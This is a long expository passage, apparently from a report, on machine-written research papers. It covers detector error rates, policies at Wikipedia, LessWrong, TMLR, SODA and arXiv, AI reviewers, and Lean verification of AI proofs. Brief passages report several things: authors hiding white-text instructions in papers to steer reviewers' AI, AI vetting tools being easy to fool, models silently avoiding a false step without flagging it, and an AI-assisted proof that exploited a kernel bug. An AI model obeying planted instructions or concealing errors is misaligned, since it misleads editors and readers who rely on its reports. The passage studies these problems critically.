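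*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports a reply from Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities. Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers is so far only anecdotal.

The best current detectors seem unlikely to have a gap as large as the one from 2023, since they flag so little human text. But an average over thousands of documents could hide a smaller gap if few of the writers were using a second language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) also points out that subject matter or personal habits can explain a high score, so a fair test has to compare an original text with an edited version by the same author.

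### What share of flags are wrong

The chance that a particular flag is right depends on the share of texts that are machine-written as well as on the detector's accuracy, so a benchmark score alone does not give that chance. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses this problem after a dispute over a prize-winning story.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 200 of them machine-written. Its detector catches 95% of the machine-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones, so it flags 190 machine-written papers and 8 human-written ones. About 4% of those 198 flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only 1% of human-written papers.

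In general, if m is the share of papers that are machine-written, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human papers that it flags, then

wrong share of flags = (1 − m) × f / (m × c + (1 − m) × f)

The share of wrong flags rises quickly when machine-written papers are rare:

| Machine-written papers, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
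| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |

In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, one human abstract in 5,000 was wrongly flagged. At that rate, the first conference would expect only 0.16 wrong flags, or about one every six years if it met annually. An organisation therefore needs to know its detector's false-positive rate on the kind of text it receives before it accuses anyone.

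### Why a correct flag says little about correctness

Both people and machines write technical texts that are right and technical texts that are wrong:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes | Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years |
| Machine | The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean checked | The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 because of a sign error |

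A perfect detector would show whether a machine wrote a text, but not whether the text is reliable. Changing one plus sign to a minus can ruin a proof, but it hardly affects the vocabulary or the perplexity. Skilled human detectors also rely mainly on style. Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the articles were accurate, because accuracy was not an important clue for their readers.

A flag is evidence about correctness only if machine-written and human-written texts contain errors at different rates. If 10% of the machine-written papers and 10% of the human-written papers in the earlier example of 1,000 had a serious error, about 20 of the 198 flagged papers would have one. That is also 10%, so a flag would not help an editor judge whether a paper is sound.

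Now suppose that 30% of the machine-written papers have a serious error, compared with 10% of the human ones, and that the detector catches sound and unsound papers equally often. A flag is then useful evidence, because about 29% of the flagged papers have a serious error. But if the editor rejected every flagged paper, the conference would lose about 140 sound papers and remove only 58 of the 140 unsound ones. Nearly all of the remaining 82 would be by people.

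These error rates are invented, and the real ones vary by task and model. A current model probably makes fewer mistakes than a typical student on routine calculus exercises. If so, evidence that a machine wrote the solution would be a reason to trust it more.

Authorship is also harder to define than the table suggests, because the wording and the ideas can come from different sources. Desai and colleagues treat the origin of each as a separate question. The rewritten *PNAS* abstracts had a machine's wording but reported research by human scientists, so correctly flagging one would not show whether the experiments were any good. If a student reworded a model's faulty proof, a detector that analyses only wording would probably classify it as human, even though the proof would still be wrong.

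### Authorship as evidence of care

The best argument for considering authorship is that it indicates how much work someone did. A person who pastes an explanation from a chatbot may not have read it, let alone thought about each sentence as a writer has to. Wikipedia's guide similarly describes tells of AI writing as possible signs of a problem, not the problem itself, but adds that even trivial ones such as broken formatting can point to more serious faults. Someone who overlooked broken formatting probably did not check the references either.

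The flood of ChatGPT answers on Stack Overflow caused trouble because people had not checked the text. It fits the reasonable inference that machine-written text is less reliable, but machine authorship doesn't show that nobody checked the text. If a chemist uses a model to correct her English and then reads every sentence twice, her text can be flagged as machine-written just like that of someone who read nothing.

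A detector's flag also becomes weaker evidence of carelessness as more careful authors use models. Suppose that a detector flags text from 80% of careless authors and 20% of careful ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that the author was careless by four. If the shares rise to 90% and 60% as AI editing becomes normal, a flag multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

Writers who delete the signs of machine authorship make those signs even less useful for judging reliability. Wikipedia's guide advises editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem to fix, because removing them can leave all the invented references and vague claims in place while making the text harder to recognise as machine-written.

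Knowing who or what wrote a text is most useful when readers have not yet checked it and must decide how closely to look, and it becomes less useful as they check more. Once someone has run the code or found the flaw in a proof, knowing the author adds little to what they know about that result, though it may still affect how far they trust the same author's next result.

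## What editors, conferences and online communities require

Writing a paper takes much less work than it used to, but checking one takes about as long as ever, and most of the people who check papers are volunteers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes how a journal turned down a paper without review because submissions had outgrown its supply of reviewers. *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心Pro, 2026) reports that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), whose reviewers and editors are all unpaid, received three times as many papers as a year earlier and 13 times as many single-author papers. One person submitted five in a day. TMLR's editors rejected about 6% of papers without review in 2023 and now reject about 53%.

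Editors and moderators have mostly responded in one of four ways.

| Response | Example | What people must do | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | English Wikipedia | Write the text themselves | Text pasted from a chatbot with obvious traces | Human errors, and machine text that someone has tidied up |
| Label | LessWrong | Mark passages that a model wrote or heavily rewrote | Model-written text posing as a person's own experience | Mistakes that the author sincerely believes |
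| Disclosure | SODA, an algorithms conference | State how they used AI | Little by itself, but it shows reviewers where to look | Authors who lie or leave things out |
| Questions | TMLR | Explain their own paper | Authors who do not understand what they submitted | Invented data, and errors that the author shares |

### Wikipedia's ban

In August 2025, editors of the English-language Wikipedia agreed that people could nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion. This skips the usual discussion among editors, during which an article can stay online for a week. The clearest cases contain words a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

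In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors went further and prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with two exceptions: writers may have a model copyedit their own text, and they may use machine translation to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. Since September the site's editing software has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot.

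The ban saves volunteers a lot of time, because they can spot a leftover chatbot phrase in seconds, while comparing each sentence of an article with its source can take hours. The editors also had some evidence that the text was unreliable. In January, the Wiki Education Foundation, which teaches people to edit the site, had warned that chatbot text often failed when checked against its sources. But like Stack Overflow's ban, the rule is about who wrote the text, so editors may delete an accurate article, and a contributor who removes the obvious traces may get an inaccurate one through.

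When organisers enforce a ban with a detector, the result also depends on the detector's settings. In 2026 the NeurIPS conference accepted position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, only if people had written most of the text. The detector Pangram rated 273 of the 971 submissions as 100% AI, 机器之心Pro reports. The organisers then tried a setting that analysed the text in medium-sized pieces, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. With a 90% cutoff, the choice of setting would have determined whether almost a third of the submissions were rejected.

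### Labels and testimony on LessWrong

LessWrong, a forum for long essays, many of them about AI, adopted a policy on model-written text in 2025. Established members could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They were not to include anything they had not verified or did not understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. That is enough to read the post several times, but probably not to check ten references or a difficult proof. First-time writers could not use any AI-written text.

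In 2026 the moderators revised the policy. Members may now include model-written text if they put it in a marked block. This applies to text that a model wrote and a person edited, and to text that a person wrote and a model substantially rewrote. Members do not need a block if a model changes a few scattered sentences, but they do if it rewrites several in a row. The site runs a detector on everything outside the blocks and automatically rejects posts that score too high, even those by established members.

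The moderators' main reason is that a post should be its author's own testimony. When someone writes "I was surprised by this" or "that step felt wrong to me", readers learn what that person noticed and how it struck them. The moderators argue that if a model made up the surprise, later editing usually cannot turn the sentence into testimony. The same applies to much technical writing. "I ran this on three computers and it crashed on one" is useful evidence only if somebody did run it. The argument is much weaker for a proof, because a reader can check each step without relying on anyone's experience.

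Some members objected that the label covers too much. The AI researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of earlier posts, and edits the result. Nanda feared that readers would take the label to mean "slop" and skip posts that had taken real work, and suggested a scale of AI involvement instead. Another suggestion was a statement that the author stands by the content as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people, including experienced members, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of them. Nanda's posts turned out not to need a label, because the moderators counted the editing as light and the detector had scored the posts at zero. This worried another member, who suspected that, in practice, the detector and the moderators' instincts determined which posts needed a label.

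One exchange supports the moderators' doubts about self-assessment. A member who used Claude to clean up dictated drafts protested that the policy would spoil a long series of posts that was already two-thirds finished. The member later said the drafts were "basically useless" and every sentence needed rewriting. The drafts had seemed good enough because the member already understood the ideas and filled in the missing explanation without noticing. The member blamed the dictation more than Claude, so the case shows how hard it is to judge one's own explanation, with or without a model.

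Another member argued that the policy rewards people who break it. Scrupulous writers give up a tool that saves time, so those who secretly use it end up writing more of the site. This member wanted the site to measure effort directly, for instance by recording how long people spend editing a draft. Such a system would be harder to build than a detector, and anyone could leave a draft open while doing something else.

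### The argument over disclosure

Many journals and conferences allow AI but want authors to report how they used it. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that detailed reports should be compulsory in mathematics. Kretschmer had long favoured disclosure but came to see it as urgent while choosing papers for SODA 2027, which received about 50% more submissions than its organisers expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile were low-quality and relied heavily on AI.

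Half of the 12 papers were obviously bad, but the rest were harder to identify. One earned good scores from experts who had read its first few polished pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The experts had not broken any rule, because SODA guarantees only that reviewers will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages. Another team admitted that they had never read their own paper. They had submitted it to see whether a machine-written paper could get past referees, and planned to train their paper-writing model on the referees' comments.

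SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer calls its policy too vague to be useful. Authors who ignored it rarely faced a penalty, and few who followed it gave enough detail to help. Kretschmer's own essay has a better disclosure. It names the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), states that a person wrote all the text, and lists what the model did, such as finding historical examples and helping with the bibliography. A sceptical reader therefore knows to check the examples and references first. A similar note on a proof might read, "A model found the proof of Lemma 4, and both authors have checked it line by line," so that a referee with only an hour would know to start with Lemma 4.

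Other mathematicians have also called for disclosure. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes a document that grew out of a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers in Leiden and includes disclosure among its main recommendations. But authors have a reason to stay quiet if colleagues think less of work that involved AI. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) argues that a blanket "we used AI" makes this worse because it invites more suspicion than many uses deserve. It recommends stating precisely what the tool did. This should help authors who used a model for something minor, but it gives those who relied on one for the central idea no new reason to admit it.

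In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, the political scientist Kevin Munger (2026), who edits one journal and reviews for others, reports receiving three papers in two months that seemed to be largely or substantially machine-written. All three came from reputable journals that required disclosure of AI use. Each time, the authors had disclosed nothing or understated what they did, and the editors refused to act when Munger told them. Some said their publisher had forbidden them to enforce the rule. Munger thinks an unenforced rule is worse than an unclear one, because it puts honest authors at a disadvantage. One reviewer identified these three papers by their style, so they cannot show how common false disclosures are.

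Munger would be happy for journals to run every paper through the AI detector Pangram, but also says editors can reject a paper for bad writing alone, which requires no detector or proof of authorship. Editors already have the power to do this, and Munger roughly estimates that a full review takes about 20 times as long as a rejection without one. In August 2026, TMLR's editors similarly made clear communication a condition of acceptance. They complained that current AI writing is often roundabout and full of jargon, and said that a paper written almost entirely by AI would probably not qualify.

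Rejecting bad prose would not have stopped the SODA paper with the polished opening and empty proofs. It is also unlikely to work for long if models keep learning to write more plainly, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. A detailed disclosure could have led referees to the later proofs, but only if the authors had been honest. The two proposals therefore suit different authors, and journals could easily adopt both. A detailed form may also be easier to enforce than a vague one, because a statement that no model touched the proofs is a definite claim that could turn out to be false. An author who only ticked a box marked "AI assistance" can always claim to have meant more than spelling.

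### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to discuss them. TMLR reported that most of them could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. 机器之心Pro gives the details from Shah's account.

| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| The author withdrew the paper | 1 |
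| The author was too busy to talk | 1 |
| The author made an appointment and did not appear | 1 |
| The author could not answer basic questions | 3 |
| The author could explain the main ideas but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| The author answered everything | 1 |

The basic questions were about what problem the paper addressed, what its symbols meant and what results it claimed. Two of the three authors who failed them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers. The third could not find where the paper supported several key results claimed in its abstract. All three were sole authors, so no coauthor could have handled those parts. Two authors later emailed answers to questions they could not answer in conversation, and Pangram rated both emails as 100% AI.

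Questions like these can also expose errors. An author who had to say what c stood for on each line of the faulty merge sort argument would probably notice that it kept growing, or reveal that they had never thought about it. But an author can understand a paper and still have made mistakes in it. The one author who answered every question had made a major error in a main conclusion. Shah found it by reading the paper, and the author then acknowledged it. TMLR invited that author to submit a corrected version and permanently rejected the other nine papers.

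Shah chose papers that were already heading for rejection, so the results do not show how many of TMLR's authors are in this position. The method is also slow. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, even with a language model's help in understanding them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to several language-processing conferences, received about 17,000 papers in May 2026. At Shah's pace, questioning all their authors would take more than 20 years of full-time work.

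TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors will have to take an automated interview before their paper can go to reviewers. The interview system, which Shah helped develop, comes from *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026). The author uploads the paper with a statement of who did what, and a language model writes questions about the parts that the author claims. Some questions ask the author to pick the correct version of a claim from the paper. Others ask the author to give the reason for a choice that the paper does not explain, define a concept that it takes for granted, or describe a realistic situation in which its method would fail.

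Payan and colleagues tested a prototype on 31 researchers, mostly doctoral students. Each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before, with 15 minutes for each set. A randomly chosen own-paper score was higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions contributed very little to this difference because anyone could search the PDF for the answers. One participant who had asked an AI to explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand scored 1.3 out of 100 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

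Those participants had little reason to study the unfamiliar paper. Someone whose publication depended on the exam might spend a week learning a machine-written paper, and the experiment does not show how well such a person would do. The developers would partly accept this, since studying the paper is part of what they want authors to do. They also acknowledge that a good score shows only that an author could check the work, not that the author did check it or that the data are real.

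A bad score can also be misleading. 机器之心Pro reports that the lowest error rate in the study was about 20%, which could mean that one genuine author in five fails. One participant lost marks for disagreeing with the grading program about something the participant had designed. Payan and colleagues warn against treating a failed exam as proof that someone broke the rules. Participants wanted human oversight and a way to appeal.

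### arXiv's penalties

The preprint archive arXiv punishes authors whose papers contain proof that they did not check a model's work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that "incontrovertible evidence" of this would lead to a one-year ban. After the ban, the authors may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. According to 404 Media, Dietterich's examples included hallucinated references and remarks that a model had left in the text, such as a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that Dietterich announced this on the social network X, not on a formal arXiv page.

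*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 10 arXiv papers that describe their own results as placeholders or leave blanks for them. One of the ICLR papers has this note under several tables: "All values are simulated placeholder results and should be replaced by actual experimental outputs." Shah points out that such statements do not prove that the authors used AI or meant to deceive anyone. The example also shows a limit of arXiv's rule, because the tables would have looked like ordinary results if the authors had deleted the note and kept the numbers.

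Invented references are better evidence, because authors may not know which ones to delete and anyone can look them up. Even so, Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports doubts about whether arXiv's ban can be enforced. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, before the ban, nearly four in five invented references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators. Unless arXiv now screens papers routinely, the penalty will fall only on the minority who happen to be caught. According to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report, a section chair must confirm what a moderator has flagged, and authors can appeal. These safeguards matter because a real reference can fail to match a database just because its formatting is garbled, and because the ban applies to every author of the paper, including those who never saw the bad reference.

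arXiv had already restricted the papers that are easiest to generate. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. HKUST Library quotes the explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results. Review articles are a sensible target, given that they contained more invented references than other papers in Topaz's biomedical data. But the rule hands the checking to journals and conferences that are themselves short of reviewers, and journals left most of the invented references in Zhao and colleagues' bioRxiv papers in place.

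### Machine-written reviews at ICLR

Reviewers, like authors, may be tempted to have AI write for them. In November 2025, Pangram's developers estimated that AI had fully written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. AI probably did write the text of most of the flagged reviews, but the flags cannot show whether the reviewers read the papers.

Payan and colleagues list common rules at conferences and publishers. Reviewers may not give confidential papers to AI systems that the organisers have not approved, or leave the evaluation to a model, although some venues allow limited help with language. Authors may not hide instructions in a paper to influence a reviewer's AI, for example by adding a request for a positive review in white text. Some venues, including ICLR, do not accept AI systems as authors and hold the human authors responsible for everything in the paper.

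### Second-language writers and newcomers

Rules about wording are hardest on people who write in a second language, who often have the best reason to use a model. Wikipedia's exceptions for copyediting and translation help them. LessWrong's rule is harder on them, because a model that makes a rough English paragraph fluent has usually rewritten several sentences in a row, and the result then needs a label. Munger's advice to reject bad prose could also hurt these writers if editors mistake clumsy English for empty writing. Editors can reduce that risk by asking whether a paragraph makes a definite claim, since a paragraph with awkward grammar can still make one.

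Questioning authors avoids judging their prose, but Payan and colleagues recognise that language skills, disability, anxiety and career stage can all affect how well people perform in an exam. Participants also worried that the exam would partly test English and typing speed. Journals could offer more time and let authors answer in their strongest language.

Newcomers face the most new barriers because editors often decide whom to trust by their past work. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the papers submitted in May came from authors with no available publication record. From October, each submission must come with someone qualified to review or oversee other papers. Submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. This is fair in that people who add to the workload should share it, but a student without an established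 co-author has to rely on luck. ACL Rolling Review plans a mentoring system to help newcomers qualify.

TMLR limits how many papers each author can submit in a year. Someone who always writes alone may submit two, and someone who always writes with eight others may submit nine. If a paper with nine authors had counted as only one-ninth of a paper for each of them, the second person could have submitted 18, and researchers would have had more reason to add names to their papers. Active reviewers get double the allowance. Two papers a year should be enough for most careful people working alone, and unlike a lottery, this rule guarantees a beginner the chance to submit something.

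## Checking the content itself

Rules about authorship and disclosure can keep out some careless work, but someone still has to check the rest for errors. Readers can make several checks in a few minutes. Others take a language model, a large computer or days of an expert's time, and even the most demanding ones miss some kinds of error.

### Checks a reader can make

Readers can catch invented references, and real ones that do not support the claim, by opening the cited sources, but this cannot reveal a source that the text leaves out. Scientific American describes a proof by an OpenAI model about how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument presented as new, although two mathematicians had published it in 2016. A reader would have had to search the earlier literature to notice this. Such a search can also help readers understand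 the argument, because the older paper may explain it better.

When an explanation relies on a theorem, the reader can look it up and check each of its conditions. This catches the faulty proof about continuous functions, which applied a fact about compact sets to an interval that isn't compact. Outside pure mathematics, a report might claim that, by the central limit theorem, the average of 100 response times from a server roughly follows a bell curve. The usual version of the theorem requires independent measurements, but an overloaded server slows many requests at once, so the response times may not be independent. If the text mentions only "a standard result", the reader can ask which one. This check takes some knowledge of the field, and it misses mistakes in steps that use no theorem, such as slips in algebra.

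Trying a small or extreme case takes less knowledge. Suppose an explanation claims that a driver who covers 30 km at 30 km/h and another 30 km at 60 km/h averages 45 km/h, the midpoint of the two speeds. If the second speed were 1,000 km/h, the midpoint would be 515 km/h. But the first 30 km alone takes an hour, so the full 60 km must take longer and the average must be below 60 km/h. The midpoint rule is therefore wrong, and the correct average for the original trip is 40 km/h.

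A general claim can hold in any number of tested cases and still be false, and one failed case is enough to refute it. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, two points divide the inside of the circle into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. The number doubles with each added point up to five, but six points give at most 31 regions instead of 32.

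Readers can also ask what a claim rules out. "The new cache improves performance in many realistic workloads" is compatible with almost any measurement, but "The new cache halves the median response time when most requests are repeats" would be false if the time fell by only a tenth. Readers can spot empty or evasive wording this way in seconds, but they usually won't detect a claim that is precise and false.

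For software, the best check is usually to run the code, preferably in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer), because unfamiliar code could delete files. Running it exposes calls to functions that don't exist and wrong outputs, but only for the inputs somebody tries. Tests written by the same model that wrote the program are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can repeat its mistakes. If the model misreads an instruction to round fees up and writes a program that rounds them down, its tests may also check for fees rounded down, and the faulty program will pass.

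### AI reviewers

Language models can now do much of this checking, though they used to do it badly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, found 21.1% of the errors. Of the problems it reported, 6.1% matched a listed error, although some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

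In a more recent study, researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from 793 arXiv papers and search for counterexamples, specific cases where a theorem fails. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
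|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| The meaning is clear, but the literal wording has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| A minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| A major error, so that a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

An explicit counterexample is much easier to confirm than a vague objection, because anyone who understands the theorem can substitute the values and see whether it fails. Gehrunger reports that each counterexample was verified and then graded for severity, but does not state whether people or software did this. Classifying an error as minor or major also takes judgment, so the exact rates are uncertain.

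The method cannot detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, so a paper in the "none" row may still contain a circular argument or a missing step.

The percentages for major errors correspond to about 39 papers in the earlier group and 2 in the later one. At the old rate, the later group would have had about eight, so the fall is probably not due to chance alone. But two papers are too few to measure the new rate well, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample is based on larger numbers and also suggests improvement.

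Gehrunger thinks the fall is probably because some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have said privately that they do this. To explain the whole fall, these checks would have had to remove about three quarters of the major errors that the model can detect, but only a little over a quarter of arXiv papers in that period acknowledged any use of AI. Either many authors check without mentioning it, or something else contributed. Gehrunger also suggests that more of the recent papers contain AI-generated arguments, in which errors may be harder for a model to detect.

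Even if the first explanation is right, the number of errors may have fallen less than the table suggests. Suppose 10% of papers have a major error and a model can detect 60% of these, so it reports errors in 6% of papers. If three quarters of authors run a similar model first and fix everything it finds, the reported rate drops to 1.5%, close to the study's figure. But 4% of papers still have an error the model cannot detect, so the true rate has fallen only from 10% to 5.5%. As more authors use AI reviewers, a clean report from a similar reviewer will be less informative.

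Authors can also try to get a bad paper past an AI reviewer. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI might help relieve the crisis in peer review but has problems of its own. The possibility of such deception is a stronger reason to distrust an AI reviewer's approval than its objections, because a reader can check a counterexample or a specific objection to a model's answer without trusting the program that produced it, while approval gives the reader nothing comparable to check.

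### What Lean guarantees

No researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Formal proof removes much of this bottleneck. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof in a precise language. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions and results it has already checked.

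Until recently, formal proofs were too much work for ordinary papers. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Authors can also build on Mathlib, Lean's library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

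Mathematicians who are not programmers can now use Lean too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a Lean course, missing several classes and probably being its worst student. In February 2026 Taylor and a collaborator began using language models to turn their papers into Lean, and they finished two within a month. About ten hours of classes had been enough for Taylor to check that the results were formalised correctly. Taylor already knew what the theorems were supposed to mean, so an outsider checking someone else's paper would probably need longer.

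Taylor's group also uses Lean while writing a paper. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six parts that have to fit together at the end. Once Lean has checked one part, the group can take bigger risks with the others.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard runs, sets out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them and applies them to 26 Lean files behind its own pages:

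1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the text?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms that the author lists?
4. Does a second, independent kernel accept it?

Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The third question matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author could add the hard part of a proof as an axiom.

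The second kernel guards against bugs in the first. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could have proved any statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of that user's report.

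The false proof had also passed an independent kernel, nanoda, but only an old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The proof needed a different bug in each kernel to pass both, so comparing kernels is still a good check if both are up to date. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announced in October that Lean would come with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. This kernel can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. For an ordinary theorem, a wrong verdict from all the kernels now seems much less likely than a mismatch between the theorem and the text describing it.

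In Artificial Wasteland's small test, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected those statements.

### Whether the formal statement means what the prose means

Xena Project gives a deliberately faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

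The statement looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the statement fails when a, b and c are all 0 because both sides are then 0. Lean will still compile it, since a false statement can be well formed, but will not accept a proof of it. A reader who tried zeros would find the mistake in seconds.

A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean can accept the proof. If an author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and a one-line proof would be enough. The contradiction would be easy to spot in a single line, but the two conditions could be in separate definitions hundreds of lines apart.

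How much people have to check depends on the theorem. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for mistakes or tricks. By contrast, the Xena Project describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts.

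The most extreme case in Xena Project is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it whose key definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad could add extra groups to the list and leave the theorem true, which weakens this evidence.

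### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Leech and colleagues, the company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Several results were among the most important in their fields.

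About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, Xena Project reports. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had any Lean code. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. On their own, the three withdrawals are weak evidence for Lean, since more than half the papers had no Lean code and a single error caused all three. The better reason to trust the papers with Lean code is that the kernel rejects any step with the wrong sign.

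The code does not always cover the main result. Leech and colleagues counted 42% as having a complete formal proof, but warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena Project found that in about 38 of 290 results with Lean code (13%), the code did not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw "Lean code available" could easily have assumed that it did.

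Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the proof in the paper may be different from the proof that Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. In the easier one, a model receives a theorem in Lean along with a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any formal proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, it has to translate the written proof step by step. A model doing the easier task can repair a false step or avoid it by another route without flagging the error, and the written proof will still be wrong.

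They report this kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but Lean does not guarantee that a step borrowed from the written version is valid.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no automatic translator can be perfect for all texts. Authors may still be able to translate a particular paper faithfully, especially if they can explain what an ambiguous sentence means.

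### Whether anyone understands the proof

Many of OpenAI's papers were very hard to read. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as astonishing and important but calls most of the written versions "impenetrable". In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

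Some specialists did recognise the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer had already used it in published work, so this suggests that the best-placed experts can extract ideas from these papers quickly, but it does not contradict complaints from everyone else.

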